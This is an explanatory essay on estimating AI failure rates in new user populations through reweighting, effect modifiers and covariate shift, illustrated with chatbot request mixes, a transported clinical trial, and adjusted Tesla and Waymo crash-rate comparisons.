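# Effect modifiers and covariate shift in AI failure rates

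## How the mix of requests and other conditions set an AI failure rate

An AI system's failure rate is the share of requests on which it fails, over a stated population of users and requests. The population might be one month of conversations for a chatbot or a year of miles on the road for a self-driving car. What counts as a failure depends on the purpose, and can be a wrong answer to a medical question or a program that does not run. The definition includes the population because the same system, with unchanged software, can fail on 2% of one group's requests and 8% of another's.

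Developers still have to estimate how often a system will fail in public use from failures counted before release, on hired testers or old conversations. The users and requests on which they counted failures are the source population. The users and requests to which they want to apply the result are the target population, and the inference from source to target is called transport. The same problem arises in epidemiology when a doctor wonders whether a clinical trial's result holds for their own patients. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2023) gives the example of cancer trials, which under-represent African Americans even though their risk of many cancers is higher.

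A failure rate can differ between source and target because people in the target ask for different things, or because the same kind of request fails more or less often there. Either change can shift the overall rate by the same amount, so the overall rate alone is not enough to tell which one happened.

### Reweighting by request type

Suppose a chatbot receives only two types of request, coding help and medical questions, and its developer counts failures separately for each. Before release, the developer tests it on 8,000 coding requests and 2,000 medical ones, so the request mix (the share of each type) is 80% coding and 20% medical. The chatbot fails on 80 of the coding requests and 120 of the medical ones. Its conditional failure probability, the probability of failure given the request type, is therefore 1% for coding and 6% for medicine. Overall, it fails on 200 of the 10,000 requests,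 a rate of 2%.

The developer then releases the chatbot in a country where 40% of requests concern coding and 60% concern medicine. If each type fails as often as it did in testing, the developer can work out the new rate without observing a single failure there:

target rate = sum over types of P(failure given type) × target share of that type

This gives 1% × 0.4 + 6% × 0.6 = 4%. The overall rate has doubled, although the chatbot's failure rates in coding and medicine have not changed. This calculation is called reweighting because it averages the same two failure rates using the target's shares instead of the source's.

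A second method gives the same answer and is often more convenient. Instead of averaging the failure rates of the request types, the analyst weights each source case by its type's share in the target divided by that type's share in the source. In the example, each coding request gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each medical request a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The 80 coding failures then count as 40 and the 120 medical failures as 360, which makes 400 in 10,000, or 4% again. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) describes both methods. It focuses mainly on cases where privacy rules prevent access to the target's individual records, and shows that summaries of the target population can be enough. For the chatbot, the analyst needs only the percentages of coding and medical requests in the target.

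Reweighting reduces precision. The 2% figure has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.14 percentage points. The 4% figure has a larger one, about 0.32, because it depends mostly on the 2,000 medical requests, each of which counts three times. If the target consisted almost entirely of a request type that was rare in testing, the formula would still be correct, but the estimate would be too imprecise to be much use.

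Request mixes differ widely in practice. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that its users in Brazil turn to Claude for translation and language learning about six times more than the global average. The mix on a single service also changes over time. Between two of its usage reports, Anthropic (2026) saw coursework fall from 19% to 12% of conversations while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and it attributed part of the drop in coursework to students' winter holidays in some countries. A test set from November would therefore give the wrong failure rate for February even if nothing else had changed.

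In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for such differences in the wording of requests. They used WildChat, a collection of a million requests to OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, and compared batches of English prompts using a score that falls towards 0 as two collections of text become less alike. Batches from different periods scored 0.54 on average. Batches from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05. The score depends on style and phrasing as well as subject, so it cannot separate a change in request types from a change in how people word the same type.

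### A second variable

Suppose that half of the new country's requests, of each type, are in a second language which the chatbot handles badly. In that language each type fails three times as often: 3% for coding and 18% for medicine. All of the test requests were in the first language. The formula now needs a second variable, V, which here stands for the language of the request:

target rate = sum over types and values of V of P(failure given type and V) × target share of that combination

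| Request | Share of target requests | Probability of failure | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first language | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Coding, second language | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Medical, first language | 30% | 6% | 1.8% |
| Medical, second language | 30% | 18% | 5.4% |
| All | 100% | | 8.0% |

The true rate is 8%. Reweighting by type alone gives 4%, and the developer could not detect the error from the test data. The calculation and the shares were correct, but the 1% and 6% failure rates for the two types no longer applied.

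The table gives the share of each combination of request type and language, and the separate totals for type and language don't determine these shares. If the target stays at 60% medical and 50% second-language, the failure rate is 10% when every second-language request is medical. It is 6% when all the coding requests and only a sixth of the medical ones are in the second language. Sheng and colleagues make the same point about published summaries in general, noting that a short list of averages can miss interactions between variables, so weights built only on that list may be wrong.

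In this example, a request of a given type in a given language is equally likely to fail in both countries. Country affects only how many requests of each kind arrive, which makes it a mix variable. A developer who knows the shares in the table therefore doesn't need to know the country to predict the failure rate. Language is an effect modifier because it changes the probability of failure within a request type.

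This holds only because someone recorded the language. Without that record, the data would show coding requests failing 1% of the time in the old country and 2% in the new one, and medical requests failing 6% and 12% of the time, so country would look like an effect modifier. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a parallel case in which a heart transplant raises the risk of death among Romans and has no effect among Greeks. Nationality might matter there only because the surgery is better in Greece, in which case the book calls nationality a surrogate effect modifier and quality of care a causal one. A surrogate can be useful for prediction as long as its relation to the real cause is the same in the target. For country, that relation would change if the chatbot moved to a third country with a different share of second-language speakers.

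### Covariate shift, conditional shift and overlap

Machine learning has names for the two ways a rate can change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between source and target, but the probability of failure given the covariates (measured input variables, such as request type) stays the same. In conditional shift, that probability differs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "concept shift" and "concept drift" as other names for conditional shift.

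*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 essay collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, includes an illustration of covariate shift by Amos Storkey. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given smoking habits, so a model that predicts risk from habits needs no revision. The number of cancers in the population may still change. An AI's failure rate can likewise change with the mix of requests, even if its chance of failing on each kind of request stays the same.

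Reweighting corrects covariate shift but not conditional shift. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives an example from consumer panels in which a language model plays the shoppers. If the simulated panel contains too many young urban shoppers, reweighting corrects how much they count in the forecast. If the model also exaggerates how eager those shoppers are to buy, no choice of weights removes the exaggeration, and the company has to calibrate the answers against real customers or give up the estimate.

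Whether the move to the new country is a conditional shift or a covariate shift depends on what the analyst measured. If the analyst recorded only the request type, it is a conditional shift, because both types fail twice as often there. If the analyst also recorded the language, it is a covariate shift, because the four probabilities in the table hold in both countries. An analyst could go further and use the full text of every request. For a fixed chatbot, the full text almost completely determines the probability of failure, at least where the standard for a good answer does not depend on who is asking.

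The covariate-shift assumption is of little use for full texts, because almost none occurs twice. Shai Ben-David, another contributor to the 2009 collection, calls the assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts how outcomes may depend on inputs. He imagines a training sample in which every label is 1 and a test sample in which every label is 0. If no input appears in both, one fixed rule could have produced them, so the assumption holds, but nothing learned from the first sample helps with the second. The assumption is useful only for descriptions coarse enough to recur, but a coarse description may leave out something that affects the outcome, such as the language.

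The requirement that descriptions recur is called overlap, and it means that every kind of case found in the target must also occur in the source. The chatbot's test data don't meet this requirement because they contain no second-language requests. No reweighting of the data can produce the 3% and the 18%, so the developer has to collect second-language requests. Degtiar and Rose note that a cancer trial with no African American patients violates overlap only if race modifies the effect of the treatment. Likewise, it does no harm that the chatbot's test included nobody from the new country.

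### Where the terms come from

The reweighting formula is much older than the vocabulary now used for it. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces it to a paper that an actuary named Neison read to the Statistical Society of London in January 1844. A month earlier, Edwin Chadwick had compared the health of different districts by their inhabitants' average age at death. Neison objected that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, and asked what each district's average would have been if its population had the same age distribution as the metropolis. Demographers call this method direct standardization.

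The second variable also has a nineteenth-century precedent. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared the 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected if they had died at the same rates as other men their age. National death rates gave an expected 301, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. Separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside gave 392, which made doctors look rather healthy. The expected number rose because doctors lived mostly in towns, where men died younger, especially in Copenhagen.

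Westergaard advised researchers to keep dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. This is sensible, but it can only test recorded variables, and *Causal Inference* points out that chance variation obscures the comparison more as the divisions get finer.

The term "effect modifier" comes from epidemiology, where it was in use by the time Miettinen published *Confounding and Effect-Modification* (1974). Its strict meaning is narrower than the one used here for failure rates. *Causal Inference* defines an effect modifier as a variable for which the average effect of a treatment differs across levels, and notes that whether a variable qualifies can depend on how the effect is measured. Suppose a treatment raises the risk of death from 0.8 to 0.9 in one group and from 0.1 to 0.2 in another. The risk increases by 0.1 in both groups, so there is no effect modification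 when the effect is measured as a difference, but there is when it is measured as a ratio, because the ratios are about 1.1 and 2.

An AI failure rate is a level of risk, with no untreated group for comparison, so there is no ambiguity about whether an effect differs between groups. The two groups in the textbook case differ greatly in their level of risk, whether or not the effect differs between them. For failure rates, then, any variable that changes the probability of failure within a request type counts as an effect modifier. This looser sense of the term requires accounting for more variables, because a variable can leave a treatment's effect unchanged and still make a failure rate inaccurate for a new population.

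"Covariate shift" is more recent. Hidetoshi Shimodaira recalls in the 2009 collection that he thought of the term for the title of his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. When an audience member later asked about the name, he concluded that it didn't make the context clear. The paper weights each case by how common it is in the population divided by how common it is in the observations. For the chatbot, these weights are the 0.5 and the 3. Shimodaira used the weights to fit a better statistical model when the model's form is somewhat wrong, while evaluators of a finished AI system use them only to take an average.

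### Sorting the variables

In the chatbot example the probabilities were given, but the developer of a real system has to guess which of the possible factors matter. The length of time a person has used a chatbot is a good candidate. The trade publication PPC Land reports that, in the usage study Anthropic published in March 2026, people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded more often than newer users, even after the analysts controlled for the type of task, the model and the country. This result would be expected if experience were an effect modifier, but also if it were only a surrogate, because people who kept failing gave up before their sixth month or because experienced users bring easier problems of the same type.

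*Causal Inference* regards the transport of effects between populations as an "unverifiable assumption" that relies heavily on knowledge of the subject. It suggests that most experts would apply the effects of cholesterol-lowering drugs in Europeans to Canadians, but would not apply the health effects of an extra $100 of household income in Niger to the Netherlands. AI developers are somewhat better placed, since they can run the same system on new requests and count the failures. But counting costs money, and the target population of requests does not yet exist before release.

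Applying a failure rate to a new population raises two questions. The first is which variables need to be measured and which can be safely ignored. The second is how to tell, from the data available at the time, whether a variable changes only what people ask for or also how often the system fails on the same kind of request.

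## Which variables must be measured: a trial carried from Los Angeles to New York

Researchers in Los Angeles run a randomised trial of a treatment and measure its effect in every age group. Doctors in New York, where people are older on average, want to know its effect there but cannot repeat the trial. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use this invented case and two variations to show that the right calculation depends on why the cities differ. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's failure rate and leads to a rule for which variables a developer has to measure.

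### Age, language skill and blood pressure

In the first example, age changes how well the treatment works. Pearl and Bareinboim give no figures, but suppose the treatment lowers the risk of an illness by 1 percentage point in younger people and by 5 points in older people. If a quarter of the people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 points. If half of New Yorkers are older, the average effect in New York is 3 points. This is reweighting again, with age groups in place of request types. It gives the right answer if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim ask why anyone should expect this.

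In the second example, the researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill affects neither who takes the treatment nor how well it works, but older people tend to have more of it. Suppose that in Los Angeles all the older people and a third of the younger people are skilled. Half of the population is then skilled, and half of the skilled people are older, so the treatment lowers risk by 3 points among skilled people and by 1 point among the rest. In New York, three quarters of the population is skilled. The doctors have to decide whether to correct the Los Angeles result for this difference.

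The answer depends on age, which they did not record. New York may have the same age distribution as Los Angeles, but people there may acquire the skill at a younger age. Or New York may have more older people, with skill related to age as it is in Los Angeles.

| Why more New Yorkers are skilled | Share of New Yorkers who are older | True effect in New York | Los Angeles result, uncorrected | Los Angeles result, reweighted by skill |
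|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people learn sooner | 25% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| The population is older | 62.5% | 3.5 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

If New Yorkers simply learn the skill sooner, the Los Angeles result holds in New York without correction, and reweighting it by skill introduces an error. If New Yorkers are older, the uncorrected result is far too low, and reweighting by skill closes only a third of the gap. Because the skill records are identical in both cases, Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that choosing the formula requires knowing the mechanisms that make the populations differ, which the recorded statistics alone cannot show.

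Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give a shorter version of the language example in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, where they write that no correction is needed because reading ability has no causal effect on the treatment or the outcome. This is true of their diagram, in which the cities differ only in language skill. Ignoring language skill in every case would give the wrong answer for the second row of the table.

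Language skill is a proxy, or surrogate modifier. Skilled people in Los Angeles benefit three times as much as the others only because more of them are older. *Four Types of Effect Modification* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2007) describes a similar case, in which a blood-pressure drug's effect depends on the patient's genotype. If the same gene also determines hair colour, the drug will probably appear to work differently in people with different hair colours. Its effect can also appear to vary with the mother's genotype, and even with her hair colour. Once an analyst accounts for every direct modifier, here the patient's own genotype, no other variable modifies the effect any further. An analyst who knows which modifiers are direct may therefore need to measure far fewer variables than seem to matter.

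In the third example, the variable lies between the treatment and the outcome. A drug lowers blood pressure, which prevents strokes, and the drug may also affect strokes in other ways. Suppose that 80% of the people who take it in Los Angeles reach normal blood pressure and have a 2% risk of a stroke, while the other 20% have an 8% risk. The overall risk on the drug is 3.2%. If the drug lowers blood pressure less effectively in New York, and only half of the people who take it reach normal pressure, the risk there is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%.

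The weights in this sum must come from New Yorkers who take the drug, not New Yorkers in general, because the drug changes blood pressure. The formula also assumes that the cities differ only in how people's blood pressure responds to the drug, and that New Yorkers who choose to take it do not differ from those who don't in ways that affect blood pressure. If these two groups do differ, Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomised trial in New York could supply the weights, at a higher cost.

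For a chatbot, conversation length is a variable of this kind, because the chatbot's own answers affect how long people keep talking. A developer who finds that long conversations fail more often can reweight by length, but only by using the distribution of lengths that this chatbot would produce among the new users. Logs of those users talking to a different chatbot could give the wrong weights.

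### When a variable drops out of the sum

For a failure rate, the rule about which variables to measure takes a few lines to prove. Let x stand for the request type and v for the value of some other variable V, such as the time of day. P refers to the source population and P* to the target. If requests of the same type and the same V fail equally often in both populations, the target rate is:

P*(failure) = sum over x and v of P(failure given x, v) × P*(x, v)

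Now suppose that V makes no difference within a request type, so that P(failure given x, v) = P(failure given x). The first factor is then the same for every v, and it can move outside the sum over v:

P*(failure) = sum over x of P(failure given x) × [sum over v of P*(x, v)]

The bracket adds up the target's share of type x at every value of V, which is simply the share of type x:

P*(failure) = sum over x of P(failure given x) × P*(x)

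V no longer appears in the formula. If 10% of the test requests arrived at night and 50% of the target's requests do, the developer needs neither figure, provided that the chatbot answers a given type of request as well at night as during the day. V is a mix variable, so it affects the failure rate only through the shares P*(x).

V can also go unmeasured when it does change the failure probability, provided its distribution within each request type is the same in both populations. The source's failure rate for each type then already averages over V in the right proportions. In an invented example from *Causal Inference*, a heart transplant raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points in women and lowers it by 20 in men. The average effect is zero in any population that is half women, so nobody needs to record sex to carry the result from one such population to another. In a population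 with a greater share of women, the transplant does harm on average.

The distribution must match within each type, not just in total. Suppose each country sends as many coding requests as medical ones, and half of each country's requests are in the second language, in which failures are three times as common. In the first country, 90% of the coding requests and 10% of the medical ones are in the second language, and the chatbot fails on 5% of all requests. In the second country, these percentages are swapped, and it fails on 9%.

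A developer therefore has to measure the variables that change the failure probability within a type and whose distribution within that type differs between populations. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, state the same two conditions for treatment effects. *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects* (2026) gives a formal version that requires only the modifiers that differ between populations, provided that the others have the same distribution given those. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, prove the version closest to a failure rate. In their example, six variables affect the outcome, and four of them differ between the populations. All four must be measured to transport the outcome itself, but two are enough to transport the difference between treated and untreated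 people.

In code review, a reviewer's experience can meet both conditions. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) considers an experiment on whether generative AI helps people find defects in code. Beginners may gain more from the AI than experienced developers, and experiments often recruit students because professionals are expensive. In a simulation of 1,000 people of varying experience, about 175 entered the experiment, most of them inexperienced. A plain comparison within the experiment greatly overestimated the average benefit for the whole group. Two methods that used the whole group's distribution of experience came much closer, though one of them, reweighting, gave estimates that varied a lot between runs.

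Adjusting for more variables than the rule requires can make an estimate less precise. If the chatbot's developer reweighted by time of day as well as by type, each night request would count five times and each daytime request 0.56 times. The estimated rate of 4% would still be correct on average, but its standard error would rise from 0.32 to about 0.54 percentage points. Mehrotra and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 5,000 datasets for each of three set-ups. Among the sets of variables that gave correct averages, errors were largest when the only added variable differed between the populations but had no effect on the outcome. They were smallest when the set included every cause of the outcome, even those that did not differ. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) reports similar results for reweighting specifically.

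Mehrotra and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look first for causes of the outcome, even though differences between the populations are easier to notice. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer should ask what makes requests fail before asking how the new users differ from the old ones.

### What the rule assumes

The rule that only effect modifiers must be measured depends on several conditions. The most basic is that the developer knows the target's request mix. Request type itself modifies the overall failure rate, since coding requests fail 1% of the time and medical ones 6%. If the developer expects 60% of requests to be medical and the true figure is 80%, the overall rate will be 5% instead of 4%, even with no conditional shift. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) lists the target's input distribution as something covariate-shift methods take as known, but before a release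 the developer has to forecast it.

Overlap must also hold, meaning that the source must include every kind of case found in the target. Where it doesn't, Colnet and colleagues suggest limiting the claim to the part of the target that the source covers. For the chatbot, this would mean giving a failure rate for first-language requests only. When a developer uses public chat logs in place of real traffic, the logs can also lack whole kinds of request.

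The system and the way of counting failures must also stay the same. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) notes that these methods correct only for differences in the distribution of effect modifiers, and assume that the setting, treatment and outcome are the same. *Causal Inference* adds another difficulty, interference, in which treating one person affects another's outcome, as when a sociable person who starts exercising persuades friends to join in. Separate conversations with a chatbot interfere little with each other, but AI agents editing the same code could interfere a lot, because one agent's mistake becomes part of another's task.

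*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) lists consistent measurement among its assumptions, along with coverage of the target population's range. If the testers counted a medical answer as a failure only when it was dangerous, and reviewers in the new country also count answers that are merely unhelpful, the failure rate will rise even though the answers are no worse.

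### Splitting a request type

Whether a change is labeled "conditional shift" depends on how finely the developer sorts requests into types, just as it depended earlier on whether the analyst had recorded their language. In the chatbot example, 120 of the 2,000 medical test requests failed, a rate of 6%. Suppose 1,000 of those requests were dosage lookups, which fail 2% of the time, and 1,000 were triage questions, which fail 10% of the time. In a triage question, a user describes symptoms and asks how urgently to see a doctor. Dosage lookups then account for 20 of the failures and triage questions for 100. If the target's medical requests are 25% dosage lookups and 75% triage, the medical rate there is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%.

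A developer who sorts requests only into coding and medical will see a conditional shift, with the medical failure rate rising from 6% to 8%. One who separates dosage lookups from triage will see failure rates of 2% for lookups and 10% for triage in both populations, and could have predicted the 8% from the share of each in the target population.

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general expression for such hidden shifts. In its simplest form, the shift within a recorded category is the strength of the unrecorded modifier multiplied by the difference in its average value between the populations. Triage questions fail 8 points more often than dosage lookups, and their share of medical requests is 25 percentage points higher in the target, so the shift is 8 × 0.25 = 2 points. A modifier causes little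 or no shift if its share is the same in both populations or if it hardly affects failure.

The questions could always be split into narrower types. Triage questions about infants may be harder than those about adults, and the wording can matter even when the question is the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' answers to benchmark questions and to paraphrases of them, and concludes that benchmarks with fixed wording may be a reasonable way to compare models but overestimate their absolute performance. However, each split leaves fewer failures per group, and the 20 failures on dosage lookups are already few enough for chance to matter.

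Asiaee and colleagues point out that an analyst who has no outcomes from the target cannot test whether such a hidden shift exists, so they propose assuming a limit on its size. Applied to the chatbot, the method might assume that any outcome, failure or success, is between two thirds and 1.5 times as likely in the target as in the source. The medical failure rate would then lie between 4% and 9%. A developer can also calculate how large a shift would push the rate above an acceptable level. If that level were 7.5%, the shift would have to exceed a factor of 1.25. The method does not reveal the true factor, so someone still has to judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

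### What a fixed model changes

To apply the Los Angeles trial's result to New York, someone has to judge whether people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim record such judgements in diagrams, where arrows run from causes to effects and a square node points at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out a square at the outcome means assuming that the outcome arises in the same way in both populations. In medicine this assumption is about bodies that nobody fully understands, whereas for a language model much of it is a fact about the software.

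A language model takes an input and produces a probability distribution over possible outputs. If the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), settings, tools and full input stay the same, so does the distribution, whoever is asking. The full input is everything the model receives, including the operator's hidden instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories of the user, attached files and whatever the tools return. A user's country or age can change the output only by changing that input.

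So if x in the proof is the full input, no other variable needs to be measured, as long as the same output counts as a failure in both populations. VanderWeele and Robins's point about direct modifiers leads to the same conclusion, because the input is then the only direct modifier. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption where the inputs cause the outcome, and here they do so through a computation that the developer can run again.

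A conditional shift in a fixed model can therefore come from categories that are too coarse, as with dosage and triage, or from context that the model received but the developer did not log. It can also come from a difference in what counts as a failure. Suppose a chatbot that doesn't know where its users are tells everyone who asks how to call an ambulance to dial 911. The same question gets the same answer in the United States and Britain, but the answer is wrong in Britain.

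The argument depends on the model staying fixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, warns that a provider's model may give different responses six months later under the same name. The model's developer can keep a copy of the tested version, but an outside evaluator using the provider's service may not know that the model has changed and could mistake the effect of an update for a difference between users.

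A modifier's strength also differs from one model to another. Language skill had no effect in New York, but the language of a request does affect how well language models perform. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests models on mathematics problems in many languages and predicts results for a language left out of the fitting. Its predictions were off by 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and by about 6 for a particular model in that language. Some individual errors were much larger. Apertus-70B, for example, scored 23% in English, although its size and the language's features implied 75%. Results from other models can therefore suggest that language needs measuring, and roughly how hard a language is, but developers still have to measure their own model's failure rate in it.

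The argument also doesn't remove the need for categories, because full inputs hardly ever recur. It is most useful for finding out why a rate has changed. Suppose that medical requests failed 6% of the time in testing and 8% after release, and that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The developer can ask the original graders to mark the answers that users actually received. If the graders find 6%, the two rates were measured by different standards of failure. If they find 8%, the developer can send the logged requests to the same model again and have the same graders mark the new answers. If the rate stays at 8%, the medical requests have changed and the category needs splitting. If it falls back to 6%, the model received something in real use that is missing from the log.

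## Crash rates of driver-assistance systems and the role of road type

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance its cars travel between crashes with Autopilot on and with it off. The distance was 1.46 to 2.35 times as long with Autopilot on, depending on the quarter. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars of all kinds crash less often per mile, so road type affects this comparison as request type did for the chatbot. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of the advantage would remain if both sets of miles came from the same mix of roads.

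### Adjusting Tesla's figures for roads and drivers

Tesla counted a crash whenever an airbag or another active restraint deployed. It published only averages, without the miles or crash counts behind them, and did not break them down by road or driver. Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, had to get the missing numbers from other sources.

Goodall took the share of miles driven on each road type from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that recorded everyday driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles and 30% of their other miles on roads with a speed limit of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways. The crash rates for each road type came from a study that recorded 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014. They had 386 crashes of roughly comparable severity per 100 million miles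 on freeways and 776 on other roads, about twice as many. They drove 28% of their miles on freeways.

In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas crashed 23.9 times per 100 million miles with Autopilot on, and 93% of those miles were on freeways. If other roads are twice as dangerous as freeways for Autopilot too, its rate was about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere, because 0.93 × 22.3 + 0.07 × 44.9 = 23.9. With the national road mix, in which 28% of miles are on freeways, the rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The rate without Autopilot hardly changes, because those miles already resembled the national mix.

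| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | Autopilot on | Autopilot off | Reduction with Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |
| Adjusted for road type and driver age | about 43 | about 55 | 22% |

The adjustment cut the average reduction across all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%. The adjusted results varied a lot by quarter, with Autopilot doing 9% worse in the last quarter of 2019 and 32% better in the next.

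To adjust for age, Goodall used a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Nearly half were between 55 and 74, and fewer than 1% were under 25, an age group that makes up 12% of licensed American drivers and crashes about twice as often as average. Adjusting to the national age distribution raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. Goodall did not know whether older owners use Autopilot more than younger ones, so the adjustment raised the rates with and without Autopilot by the same proportion and did not change their ratio.

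### How far the 10% can be trusted

The result depends heavily on how much more dangerous other roads are than freeways. If k is that ratio, the national road mix cancels out of Goodall's comparison and leaves:

adjusted ratio = published ratio × (0.30 + 0.70k) / (0.93 + 0.07k)

The published ratio of the crash rate with Autopilot to the rate without it averages 0.57. Adjusting for road type with Goodall's k of 2.01 raises the ratio to about 0.9, but other plausible values of k give very different results.

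| Source of k | k | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded American drivers, airbag crashes only | 0.9 | 47% lower |
| The same drivers, the wider category Goodall chose | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| Value at which the advantage disappears | 2.3 | equal |
| Tesla's manually driven cars, as reported in 2025 | 2.97 | 19% higher |

The 0.9 rests on only about nine crashes, so Goodall had good reason to choose the wider category. The engineer Phil Koopman calculated the 2.97 in *New Tesla FSD safety data* from a baseline of 1.5 million miles between major collisions on highways and 505,000 on other roads, which Tesla derives from its own manually driven fleet. The figure comes from later years and uses Tesla's definition of a highway, so it does not show that Autopilot was more dangerous than manual driving. But it is close enough to 2.3 to make even the direction of the result uncertain.

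Goodall's method also uses the same k with Autopilot on and off, which assumes that Autopilot changes the crash rate by the same percentage on every road. Road type may be too coarse a category, as "medical request" was for the chatbot. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the freeway, when crashes are more likely, so even on freeways, the miles driven with Autopilot may be easier than those driven without it.

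*Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Tesla's later reports and found a consistently lower crash rate with Autopilot on, and the gap widened over time. The paper used the same kind of borrowed road data, so the size of the gap is uncertain for the same reasons. The widening is harder to dismiss because a fixed correction cannot produce a trend, so either Autopilot improved or people began using it on easier roads.

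### Tesla's newer comparisons

Tesla now bases its safety claims on a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and reports highways separately from other roads. Koopman calls the split a good start but finds the definition of a highway unclear. He also objects to the use of the average American car as the baseline. Cars with FSD on travel 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 5.9 times as far as Tesla's estimate for the average American car. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, travel 5 million miles, which reduces the ratio to 1.8. Part of the remaining difference may come from FSD being used on easier miles, or from differences between drivers who use it and those who don't.

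Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but had compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. When a former federal statistician counted only airbag crashes for both, Tesla's claimed advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. Reweighting by road type could not have corrected this error, because the two figures used different definitions of a crash. Reuters adds that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and that newer cars of most brands have better safety equipment.

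Road mix accounts for part of the safety advantage that Tesla reports for Full Self-Driving (FSD) in Europe. According to EVwire, an electric-vehicle news site, cars with FSD on had 3 collisions in 65.5 million kilometres of highway driving, and manually driven Teslas had 137 in 578.1 million. On other roads, cars with FSD on had 9 collisions in 36.6 million kilometres, and manually driven Teslas had 490 in 717.6 million. Tesla combines these figures to claim that FSD is 4.1 times safer. But FSD covered 64% of its distance on highways, compared with 45% for manual drivers. Reweighting FSD's collision rates to the manual drivers' road mix reduces the advantage to about 3.1 times.

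On these figures, FSD's advantage is about fivefold on highways but less than threefold on other roads. If this difference is real, Goodall's assumption of one percentage for all roads would not hold for FSD. But three collisions are too few to tell, since they are compatible with a highway advantage anywhere between about 1.8 and 25 times.

### Waymo's benchmarks by road type and city

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes much more detailed comparisons. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives human drivers' crash rates in five urban areas, separately for freeways and surface streets (all other roads). All five authors work for Waymo, so they are helping to set the standard for judging their own employer's product. The rates are based on public crash and mileage records from 2023, so other researchers can repeat the work.

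Crashes with a reported injury were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the area. Cities differed even more, with a freeway injury rate of 2.4 per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix.

Ignoring road type biases a comparison in a predictable direction. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 2 on surface streets, and split their miles evenly, for an average of 1.5. Compared with that average, a driverless car that is exactly as safe as they are will seem to crash a third less often if it drives only on freeways, and a third more often if it drives only on surface streets. Scanlon and colleagues warn of both errors, and of a similar one with cities. A system with the same rate of fatal freeway crashes as Atlanta's human drivers would look average in Atlanta, but its rate would be almost three times that of human drivers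 in Phoenix.

City is probably a proxy for other causes. Scanlon and colleagues list candidates including traffic density, weather, speeds, drivers' ages and local differences in how many crashes reach police records, but leave separating them to later research. They also warn against using minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones. Pedestrians are involved in at most 1% of police-reported freeway crashes but in 9% to 21% of fatal ones. Confirming a 25% reduction in fatal freeway crashes would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles of driving, depending on the area.

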